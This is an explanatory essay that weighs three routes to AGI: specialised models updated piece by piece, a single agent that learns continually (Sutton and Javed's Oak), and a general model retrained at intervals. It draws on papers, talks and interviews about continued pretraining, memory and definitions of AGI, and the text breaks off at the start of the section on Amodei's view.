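# Whether AGI can be reached by combining specialised models with continual learning instead of full retraining

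## What the question asks and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. Most current attempts to reach it use very large neural networks, which developers train at great expense, release in a fixed state and later replace. Some researchers favour combining many specialised models instead, and updating them piece by piece as they gain experience, without retraining the whole system. Whether that could work depends partly on how models learn and partly on what counts as AGI.

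### How developers make and update a model

A neural network consists of simple connected processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the network has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they prepare the model for use by training it further on examples from a chosen domain, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then combine one or more models with other software, such as a chat interface,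 web access and content filters, release the resulting system, and continue to monitor and update it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even a model's first training can happen in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, reports a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining, another 2 trillion of specialised data for a middle stage, and 640 billion for a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

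A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Developers have good reason to be cautious, because if every user's reaction altered the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could wear away its original training. But a model with fixed weights goes out of date, and its developer eventually replaces it.

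Developers can update a model by full retraining or by continued training. Full retraining means training a new model from random weights on the old and new data together. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes it as often the only remedy applied to an outdated model. Continued training starts from the existing weights and trains them further. The Transformer article overlooks this option and makes the common mistake of saying that developers must use full retraining, as a reader correctly pointed out underneath the article.

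Coding models are a clear example. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, made its model Composer 2. The team took Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion weights, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, the team gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code got higher rewards after the reinforcement learning. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

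Continued training can also use more computing power than the base model's entire pretraining, as Cursor's post-training of the earlier Composer 1.5 did. Outside programming, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) continued the pretraining of two NVIDIA models, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights, to improve their Southeast Asian language skills while trying to preserve their reasoning and coding.

These cases show that developers can update a model without retraining it from scratch, but not that the result is as good as full retraining would have produced. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two approaches directly. The researchers took a pretrained model with 405 million weights and trained it further, in one case on more English text and in the other on German. Half of the training material in this second phase was replay, meaning old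 data mixed in with the new to limit catastrophic forgetting (the sharp loss of earlier abilities that follows training on new material alone). In both cases the model matched or beat one trained on the old and new datasets together, judged by average prediction error. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and the comparison covered only one update, while a system that learned for years would need hundreds.

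The leading laboratories publish little about how they develop their most advanced models, so it is harder to tell how often they start again from random weights.

### Three places to keep what a model learns

The essay *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Suppose a language model controls the robot, and on Monday its owner tells it that the hall fern needs water only once a week and has just had some.

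That remark first enters the context window, the text and other input that the model can process at once. While it stays there, the robot leaves the fern alone. This is in-context learning, in which behaviour changes without any change to the weights. Context windows have become very large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. But they still fill up, and a new session starts without the old text, so if nothing else is done, the robot may well overwater the fern on Tuesday.

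An external store solves the immediate problem. Software around the model writes a line in a database ("hall fern, weekly, watered Monday"), finds it again on later days and puts it back into the context window. This works as long as the software finds the right line when the model needs it. Anthropic's Claude keeps information about individual users in a separate database of this kind.

The last place is the model's weights. The robot's developer could train the model on several months of plant care, including its mistakes. The developer might adjust the whole network or train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model (LoRA is the usual method). If the training goes well, the robot gets better at looking after ferns, including ones it has never seen, without looking anything up.

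The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, and counts only the latter as continual learning. A thousand entries in a plant diary would not necessarily make the robot quicker to notice a sick plant. Another essay, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, describes the reverse problem. If a company retrains its model every month on records of successful work, the model's general picture of the world improves, but its picture of the present situation still exists only in the context window. The robot would become a better gardener each month but still not know whether it had watered the fern the day before.

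A developer can combine monthly retraining with a diary, so the essay's conclusion that monthly retraining is only a stopgap may be premature. A broader definition of continual learning, as gaining competence from a sequence of experience while keeping the earlier abilities that are still useful, allows for this combination. Under that definition, all three places can contribute, and experiments must determine how much each does.

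### What counts as AGI

The definition at the start of this section comes from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. It concerns only results, and sets no condition on the number of models or where they store what they learn. The standard is still demanding, because people routinely start an unfamiliar job and become good at it over some months. A system that didn't improve after its first day would fail, however much it knew at the start.

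*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and measures progress towards it with a score out of 100. Systems can earn up to ten points in each of ten domains adapted from a leading theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Both got zero for long-term memory storage. In August 2026, the paper's website listed no newer models.

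To test storage, an examiner gives the system some information, such as a few invented people and their hobbies, or a made-up cipher with a name. In many of the tests, the system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experience. The examiner asks the questions in a new session, with external tools switched off. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and retrieval from databases as "capability contortions", ways of using one strength to hide a weakness. They suggest that real long-term memory might take the form of an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

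On this test, the robot would have its diary switched off and score zero for storage, even if every plant in the house were thriving. The rule's example of an external tool is internet search, so it is arguable whether the rule covers a diary built into the product, but the paper's remarks on retrieval suggest that it does. On this reading, a system that relies on a database for its memories cannot score above 90 points, and AGI requires 100. The definition therefore all but settles, before any experiment, that weights must change after release.

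Reynolds (2025) thinks in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting makes the score too generous to forgetful systems. A model could score zero for storage and still get nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with 90 points and no storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

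A later framework from Google DeepMind leads to nearly the opposite result. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, with learning and memory as separate entries, but they judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They would test the whole system, including built-in tools and modules, and they do not require any particular kind of memory, so the robot could pass using its diary. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet for a historical date, a question about the date measures searching rather than memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools. A good database would not be enough for full marks, because their list includes learning a skill through practice, and they think AI systems should be able to acquire and retain new skills over time.

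The definition from Tomašev and colleagues is closer to this second framework, and it has the advantage of assuming less about how an AGI must be built. A team of models can qualify, and so can a frozen model with excellent external memory, if it can do the work. Much of the evidence about external memory is irrelevant to someone who prefers the Hendrycks test.

### Two questions and three positions

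"Specialised models with continual learning" combines two independent questions. The first is whether the system must be a single model or can be made up of many. The second is whether its weights must change after release.

| | Weights stay fixed after release | Weights change after release |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | A downloaded copy of *Olmo 3* | Composer, which Cursor keeps training on its users' interactions |
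| **Many models** | The four-agent team that Tomašev and colleagues describe | The ecosystem of evolving models that Bell and colleagues propose |

The four-agent team is a thought experiment about writing a financial report. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, has one agent find market news and company filings, another extract the figures, and a third run code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. No agent could produce the report alone, and none of their weights change during the task. Commercial products already combine models to a small extent. ChatGPT, for example, uses several models of different sizes.

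In March 2026, Cursor described a system behind Composer, a working product, that turns users' reactions into a training signal and can deploy an improved checkpoint every five hours, according to a Daily Dose of DS course on reinforcement learning. In their proposal, Bell and colleagues expect continued pretraining and fine-tuning to remain useful, but they place their main hope in "continual compositionality", in which models and agents keep adapting and also combine and recombine as tasks require.

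The table's categories overlap somewhat. Composer's weights are updated every five hours and stay fixed in between, so one could call it a fixed model that is replaced very often. A workable test is whether the system's own experience changes the weights it already has. Composer passes this test, while a successor trained from random weights does not. The line between one model and many can also blur. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks of which only a few handle each piece of input, so only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights are active at a time. It belongs in the top row because it still operates as one network.

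Three positions correspond to cells in this table. The specialist position is in the bottom right cell, with many models that developers update separately as experience comes in. The lifelong-learning position is in the top right, and its supporters think a single agent must keep learning for as long as it operates. Periodic retraining is in the top left. Its supporters expect a general model to be enough if developers retrain it at intervals and rely on the context window and external stores in between.

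The bottom left cell, a team of fixed models, has no separate group of supporters because two other camps can claim it. The specialist camp sees it as their own system without the learning, while supporters of periodic retraining can treat it as another way to use the models they already have. If such a team reached AGI, it would show that separate models can together produce general ability and that their weights need not change after release.

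## The case for many specialists updated piece by piece

The idea that general intelligence could come from many narrow parts is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, set it out in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book about how human minds work.

### From the society of mind to AI services

In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky wrote that you can build a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself". He called the parts agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) compares them to small components of a computer program. He warns readers not to picture a human society, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not.

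The theory grew partly out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s, Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built one that looked at a structure of children's blocks through cameras and copied it with a mechanical hand. This took hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well by itself. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

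Minsky thought that diversity made minds reliable as well as capable. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of the book, he suggested that the brain keeps earlier versions of its parts and can fall back on them when a newer one fails. He also thought that a mind grows partly by finding new ways to manage the skills it already has. But as Singh notes, few people have tried to implement much of the theory, so it offers ideas but not evidence that such a system would work.

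Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to the AI industry. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers produce a growing range of services for tasks such as translation or engineering design. One of the services is developing new services. Drexler argued that a broad enough collection would itself be a general artificial intelligence, without any single agent that could do everything.

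He pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering part of it. To find the right tile, software could represent an incoming task as a list of numbers, the vector q, and each service as another vector, k. It would then choose the service with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. An algorithm from 2017 could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. It is harder to train the vectors so that closeness predicts how well a service will do the task, and Drexler left that problem to future experiments. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a service that develops new ones, and the first user has to wait while that service collects data and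 trains a model.

Drexler separated learning from doing, so a translation service, for example, doesn't have to learn while it translates. Its developers can collect experience from many copies at once, as a carmaker can from millions of miles of driving a day, and then test and release an upgrade. This counts as continual learning if the system is taken to be the whole collection of services, including those that develop translators, but not if it is taken to be the translator alone.

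### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They argue that AGI may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They point out that a model can solve a PhD-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. If agents have different weaknesses, a group can cover more tasks than any of its members. An agent would pass a task to whichever other agent had the best skills or tools for it. If none could manage the task, they would break it into smaller parts, reframe it or work on it together.

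Agents can do this only if they can find and understand one another. Developers have begun to agree on shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents discover and use each other's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. If connecting an agent to the network remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later.

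On this view AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct and check the work. If people also supplied a few narrow skills that the agents lacked, this would still be AGI on the same view, but only in a weaker sense.

Their example of the financial report supports dividing up the work more than it supports training separate, specialised models to do it. The agents differ mainly in their tools, so a single model with all of those tools might write the whole report. The authors also note that the agents in a group may be copies of one base model.

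The hypothesis also allows a patchwork AGI to consist entirely of models whose weights stay fixed after release. The group can gain abilities when someone adds an agent or introduces a better orchestrator, and in agent markets one agent might buy a skill from another. The claim that the members must also keep learning therefore needs a separate argument.

### What each argument supports

The arguments for specialists and the arguments for updating are easy to run together, because the same people often make both.

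Drexler argues for division of labour on two grounds. First, many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another, so one student can learn organic chemistry without waiting for another to learn financial management. Second, merging such fields in one system brings little benefit, because running a chemical plant, for instance, requires only limited knowledge of what each specialist does. He concludes that broad ability is best built from separate, narrower abilities. This supports having many models, but it doesn't show that they need updating after release.

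Bell and colleagues add that a random group drawn from a large, intelligent population can outperform a group of that population's best individual performers, because the random group is more diverse. This may apply less to AI than to people, because models adapted from the same base are likely to share many of its blind spots.

The argument from price is that a leading model is more powerful and expensive than most tasks require. If cheaper models can do those tasks well enough, customers will choose them, and developers will produce many specialised models and routers to select among them. Tomašev and colleagues think this could continue even if leading models became much cheaper, since a specialised model might still cost slightly less.

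In a 2023 talk, machine learning researcher Colin Raffel described how his group fine-tuned (further trained) a model with 11 billion weights on a small set of examples for each task. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, which received the same examples in its context window every time it answered a question. The smaller model was more accurate and used about 1,000 times less compute to run. Fine-tuning it took about as much compute as getting 16 answers from GPT-3, so the smaller model used less compute overall after about that many questions. Raffel acknowledged that GPT-3 was already badly out of date, and that the tasks were standard language tests without open-ended conversation. The example supports using specialised models for repeated, well-defined tasks, whether or not anyone updates them later.

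The case for updating rests instead on the fact that models have faults and the world changes. Raffel (2023), in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, complained that developers release pretrained models and then never update them. He pointed out that if Python's developers had frozen it after its first release, it would lack many widely used features and thousands of bug fixes. He had first called for a change in a December 2021 blog post. His complaint is no longer true of every model. Cursor, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 further, but it did so for its own product rather than for a shared model that a community could keep improving. The need for updates also doesn't show that there should be many models, because a developer could retrain one general model from time to time.

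Local repair is the argument that best connects specialised models with continual learning. Models need changes after release, and changing weights that many abilities share can damage some of those abilities. If each module has its own weights, developers can change one without altering the others. For example, they could retrain only the tax module when tax rates change. Microsoft's *Toward modular models* points out that they could also remove a module trained on private or copyrighted data without retraining the rest.

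However, leaving the other models' weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that the whole system still works. Suppose the agent that extracts figures for the financial report is updated and starts reporting revenue in thousands of dollars. The agent that analyses trends will produce wrong results, even though nobody has changed it, so someone has to test the combined system after each update. Raffel considers this a serious difficulty even for a single shared model, because researchers typically evaluate a pretrained model on dozens of tasks, often after fine-tuning it for each one, and repeating this for every proposed change could cost too much.

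The remaining argument is that a modular system could learn from data that its owners can't share. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its records to an AI company could train a module on its own computers and contribute only the module. The system could keep learning if the hospital kept sending new versions. But Microsoft acknowledges that some methods of joining modules need access to the training data, which removes this benefit. The other methods don't guarantee privacy either. Bell and colleagues note that large models can memorise sensitive material, and a hospital's module might do the same.

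| Argument | Supports many models? | Supports updating after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Yes | No |
| Price of using a large model | Yes | No |
| Faults and outdated knowledge | No | Yes |
| Local repair | Yes | Yes |
| Data that owners can't share | Yes | Only if owners keep contributing |

### Ecosystems of models

Raffel's talk combines most of these arguments in a proposal for an "ecosystem" of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of specialised models. Software would choose the right ones for each request and combine their skills where necessary. Working out how long a penny would take to fall from the top of the Empire State Building, for instance, requires the building's height, the relevant physics and some arithmetic. Contributors would keep adding, removing and recombining models. Raffel expected the ecosystem to improve steadily, whereas a single general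 model improves in jumps, when its developer replaces it with a larger one. He also said that nobody had built such an ecosystem and that the talk was mostly speculative.

Bell and colleagues propose continual compositionality, in which an orchestrator sends each request through the appropriate fine-tuned modules and combines their outputs. They expect the combinations to change much more often than the weights, because continued pretraining and fine-tuning need a lot of data and computing power. So even in this proposal for continual learning, the fastest adaptation comes from using existing models in new ways.

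### The objection from general models

A general model can do the work of several specialists. The same chatbot can translate a letter and then check a contract, while a system that only translates can't check the contract. In 2019, Drexler could still describe AI systems as "notoriously narrow", and he doubted that a single network design would be best at choosing moves in Go, identifying faces and translating French. A single large language model can now translate, write code and describe photographs, so the narrowness of individual systems is no longer a good reason to expect that AGI will need many of them.

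General skill may also come from training on everything together. A language with little written material can benefit when a model learns it alongside related languages. Raffel said merging separately trained models can produce a similar benefit, but conceded that it generally doesn't work quite as well as training one model on all the data. Drexler's favourite example also supports broad training. He thought a translation system would improve if it had deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering, which would leave only its task narrow.

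The objection also has an economic version. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a narrow model from scratch costs 100 units per task, while training a general model costs 5,000 units and adapting it costs 1 unit per task. For N tasks, separate models cost 100N and adapting the general model costs 5,000 + N in total, including its training. The general model is cheaper from the 51st task onward, and for 1,000 tasks it costs 6,000 units instead of 100,000.

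Supporters of specialists can accept most of this, because they can now add adapters to a general model instead of training every specialist from scratch. Raffel's group developed a type of adapter called IA3, which multiplies signals inside the network by a small set of learned numbers. In his example, the base model took up tens of gigabytes and each adapter only a few megabytes, so ten thousand specialists would need roughly as much extra storage as the base model.

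Those who favour specialists for their efficiency reply that a specialist made this way keeps much of the general model's knowledge and does its own job better, or more cheaply, than a large model that relies on instructions. Raffel's comparison with GPT-3 fits this claim, since his smaller model had already been trained on many other tasks before his group specialised it. Other results he gave from 2023 were mixed. Small fine-tuned models still held the best scores on two common-sense tests, but Google's general model PaLM 2 narrowly beat Google Translate at translation. More recently, Cursor chose to specialise Kimi K2.5 for programming, which suggests that the extra training can be worth the cost.

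This is a good reason to use specialists, but it doesn't show that they can replace a general model. If every specialist starts as a copy of the same base, much of the system's general ability comes from the base, and someone has to pay for it and keep it up to date. Microsoft acknowledges that developing such models still takes a great deal of data and computing power. Updating the base could also cause problems for the specialists. Raffel hoped that adapters would still work after the base model was trained further, but presented this only as a possibility.

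Efficiency also matters less when a task is new. Nobody has trained a specialist for it, so some part of the system must understand the problem well enough to divide it among existing specialists or work out what a new one should learn. Drexler gives that job to the services that develop other services, and Tomašev and colleagues mostly give it to an orchestrator. Either way, at least one component may need much of the general ability that the specialists were supposed to provide together.

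## The case for one agent that never stops learning

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think an agent can handle tasks that nobody prepared it for only if it keeps learning for as long as it operates. They have founded a company to build such an agent.

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. In July 2026, he and Javed, his former doctoral student, left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. They explained their reasons in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia. Sutton mentioned that he had talked with the hosts that day about investing, so he had some reason to present his plans favourably.

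### The big world hypothesis

The main argument from supporters of a single agent that never stops learning is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper. According to this hypothesis, in many problems the world is vastly more complex than the agent acting in it.

The argument starts from the fact that the world contains other agents. To predict one of them perfectly, an agent would need a model as complex as the agent it is predicting. Javed concludes that the two largest AI systems in the world could never fully model each other. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of agents, adds that an agent is part of its own environment. A complete model of the environment would therefore have to include the agent, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent.

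An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, which Sutton expects to be severe. Because its capacity is limited, it does best with approximations that suit the part of the world it is in. A robot in a house full of ferns needs to know a lot about ferns and very little about cacti. If its owner replaces the ferns with cacti, the best use of its capacity changes, and it has to learn again. A robot with fixed weights has to use the same compromise in all the houses its developer had in mind.

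*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that face unfamiliar tasks, gives two reasons why Javed and Sutton don't expect building a bigger agent to help. The cheaper computing that makes bigger agents possible also brings sharper sensors, which produce more detail to model. The thesis notes that today's smartphone cameras can generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cheaper computing also fills the world with more complex agents. A program simulating a game of Go against a beginner can treat the opponent's moves as nearly random, but to simulate a game against DeepMind's AlphaZero, it needs a model of everything AlphaZero might do.

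The thesis contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If so, a sufficiently large model might need little further learning. But the two hypotheses are partly compatible, because two models could represent how ferns grow in exactly the same way and still contain no information about which fern in a particular house was dying.

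Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turned the idea into mathematics. They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, its world, and define a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour.

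No general method can calculate K, so they estimate interactivity from prediction errors. At each step, they take the squared error of a copy of the agent that has stopped learning and subtract the squared error of the agent that is still learning. For example, if the frozen copy is wrong by 3 and the learning agent by 1, the step adds 9 − 1 = 8 to the total. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this total can always use more capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

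An agent that stops learning scores zero by construction, because it is identical to its frozen copy. The proof therefore doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping plants alive, would do badly with fixed weights. Lewandowski and colleagues only speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other useful behaviour.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. A deep network with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear design, soon failed. A deep linear network, which is a much simpler kind of function, kept its interactivity high and did better with more layers. So even if the big world hypothesis is right, standard networks may be bad at the kind of learning it calls for.

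### Why not leave the learning to the context window?

Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia hosts, suggested that the weights might hold the skills all users share, while personal details stay in the context.

Javed agreed that context is useful but said the weights must be able to change too. He gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

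Notes can't easily replace this kind of learning. A patient could read "watch your feet" on the first day and still need years of practice. A robot might not have to learn the same way, since its developer could retrain the model after a sensor failed and send it a new version. But the developer would have to know about the fault and have suitable data, which is much less likely if only one robot is affected. Shibhansh Dohare, who works on continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that robots may encounter far more kinds of things than text-only systems do, so the case for learning on the spot is probably strongest for robots.

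### Synthetic data and the drone that flies by echo

Because the supply of human writing is limited, developers have trained models on synthetic data generated by programs or other models. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". He says any program that generates such data is tiny compared with the world, so it will leave out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what a particular person is thinking.

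Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. For example, a company that wanted a drone to navigate by echolocation would have to hire experts who understood the problem before it could create the right training data. The company wouldn't need those experts if the drone could learn from its own flights.

Huang pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers must have built those simulators and corrected them whenever they failed to match real roads. He doesn't object to simulation, but he wants the agent to build its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the simulator when a prediction is wrong.

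The self-driving example shows that human-built simulators can work when a task is valuable enough to justify paying engineers. Javed argues that there are too many tasks to build simulators for all of them, which is an objection about cost rather than feasibility.

Some researchers share Sutton's enthusiasm for learning from experience but worry less about artificial worlds. David Silver, Sutton's former student, who worked on AlphaGo, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build an agent that learns without pretraining or imitation. Huang and Lin describe the agent in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as learning from its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

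### The bitter lesson and modules designed by hand

Sutton already distrusted human guidance when he wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning, and leave the discoveries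 to the system.

This counts against modules designed by hand. A developer who gives a system separate modules for translation, tax and physics is assuming that knowledge divides up that way, and may be wrong. Drexler's own example of a translator that would benefit from knowing psychology and engineering suggests how easy it would be to draw the boundaries in the wrong place.

The lesson is less of a problem for specialists that develop during training. In a mixture of experts, the network learns which sub-networks should handle which inputs, so nobody has to assign them subjects. Raffel's ecosystem would fall in between, because contributors would decide each model's purpose, but software could learn to choose among them.

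Sutton thinks large language models are both a good and a bad example of his lesson. They improved enormously because they could use huge amounts of computing power, but he expects their dependence on human text to eventually hold them back. He also says skilled use of language is only about a quarter of intelligence, though he offers no way to measure this.

### Abstractions and planning

Sutton and Javed think that even perfect continual learning wouldn't be enough. In 2022, Sutton presented the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme. The second step is continual deep learning, which Sutton considers almost the most important because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. The second half of the plan covers abstractions, which let an agent think in units larger than individual movements. For instance, a person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight without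 working out each step through the airport.

Sutton wants agents to find their own abstractions because the right ones depend on the world the agent is in. Javed compares this to elite athletes, who often invent names for very specific things they do, or do them without naming them.

The proposed design is called Oak, for "options and knowledge". *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk that Sutton gave at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, lists five stages in forming an abstraction. The home robot shows how they might work:

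1. The robot constructs a feature, something worth noticing, such as whether the watering can is full.
2. It sets itself the subtask of getting the can full.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. Here the option is to hold the can under the tap until the water reaches the top.
4. It learns a model of the option's results, such as that filling the can takes two minutes and leaves the robot in the kitchen.
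5. It uses the model to plan, perhaps by watering the kitchen plants first.

Sutton says AI can already plan when it has an exact model, such as the rules of Go for AlphaGo or the rules of logic for a theorem prover. He thinks no one has yet built a system that learns its own model of the world and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system has found for itself, which makes it easier to defend.

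An Oak agent would end up with a large collection of learned skills, somewhat like Minsky's society of small agents. Unlike a team of specialists, the agent would create these skills itself and could change any of them.

### What jobs require

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, came to a similar conclusion by trying to use language models at work. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with them to help produce the podcast, and that it was hard to get humanlike work out of them. Unlike an employee, who improves over months of feedback, a model starts over with each new session. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), he compared this to teaching the saxophone to a new child at every attempt, with only written notes on the last one's mistakes.

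In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said her work had recently involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel agreed that someone could, but thought it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. People do many such tasks every day, and they keep changing.

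Patel also pointed out that developers were paying for elaborate training to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI wasn't close if they wouldn't. That argument is too simple, because employers train people who can also learn on the job, and Patel himself accepted that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once. His point about knowledge specific to one company is more convincing.

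A reader commented on the essay that a large group of AI agents could identify the skills they lacked, build the training environments and update their own models. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but it could still learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting that data. This approach would also address Javed's complaint that synthetic data depends on human experts. It would work less well for the biologist, whose laboratory may be the only one that prepares slides the way it does.

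Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually and thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the problem may be easier than it looks.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, questioned AGI as a goal in a November 2025 interview with Patel. Turing Post quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. On this view, developers should aim for a system that can learn any job, even if it knows few at the start.

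Sutskever also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is a separate problem. If a model needed thousands of examples to learn what a new employee picks up from three, letting its weights change after release wouldn't make it a good employee.

### One more training run, then copies

Sutton and Javed believe they know how to let an agent learn without losing its earlier abilities. They would partly do this by giving every weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after a new example. Most weights would barely move, so most of what the agent knew would survive. They would combine this with a version of continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps adding new random units to the network. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but they have yet to show this in a large model and hope to do so within a couple of years.

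Javed said their methods would work for language models, but not for ones that already exist. The algorithm has to work out the step sizes while the network is acquiring its knowledge, so a developer would have to train a new foundation model from scratch and couldn't start from an existing one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Avoiding full retraining later would therefore require a full training run first. Javed expects early results to be worse than those of current models, and he thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

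Oak Lab's long-term goal is a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding that many weights in memory would probably take more power. Sutton estimates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so the model would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts by then. Javed believes the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but he gave no results to support this.

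Sutton expects people to copy the first agent once it has learned enough. Each copy would start with everything the original knew and keep learning, so nobody would need to spend huge sums training its successors on the internet again. Javed also wants a copy he can teach himself, because with a shared model like Cursor's he would be competing with 100,000 other users over what it should learn.

The copies would gradually diverge. When Huang asked whether a single mind would eventually do everything, Sutton answered that there would be "a single design" but many minds. Javed added that the big world hypothesis requires this, because no single system could learn everything. The copies would still need a way to share useful discoveries. Patel reports that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested agents could do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train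 on it in batches.

The lifelong-learning position therefore also leads to many specialised agents, but unlike narrow specialists, each could learn a new job by itself.

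## The case for a general model retrained at intervals

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a general model may be able to do most jobs without its weights changing as it works. Its developer would train it on the widest possible range of material, and users would put the information it needed about their own work into its context window. When it went out of date, a better model would replace it. He argued this in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

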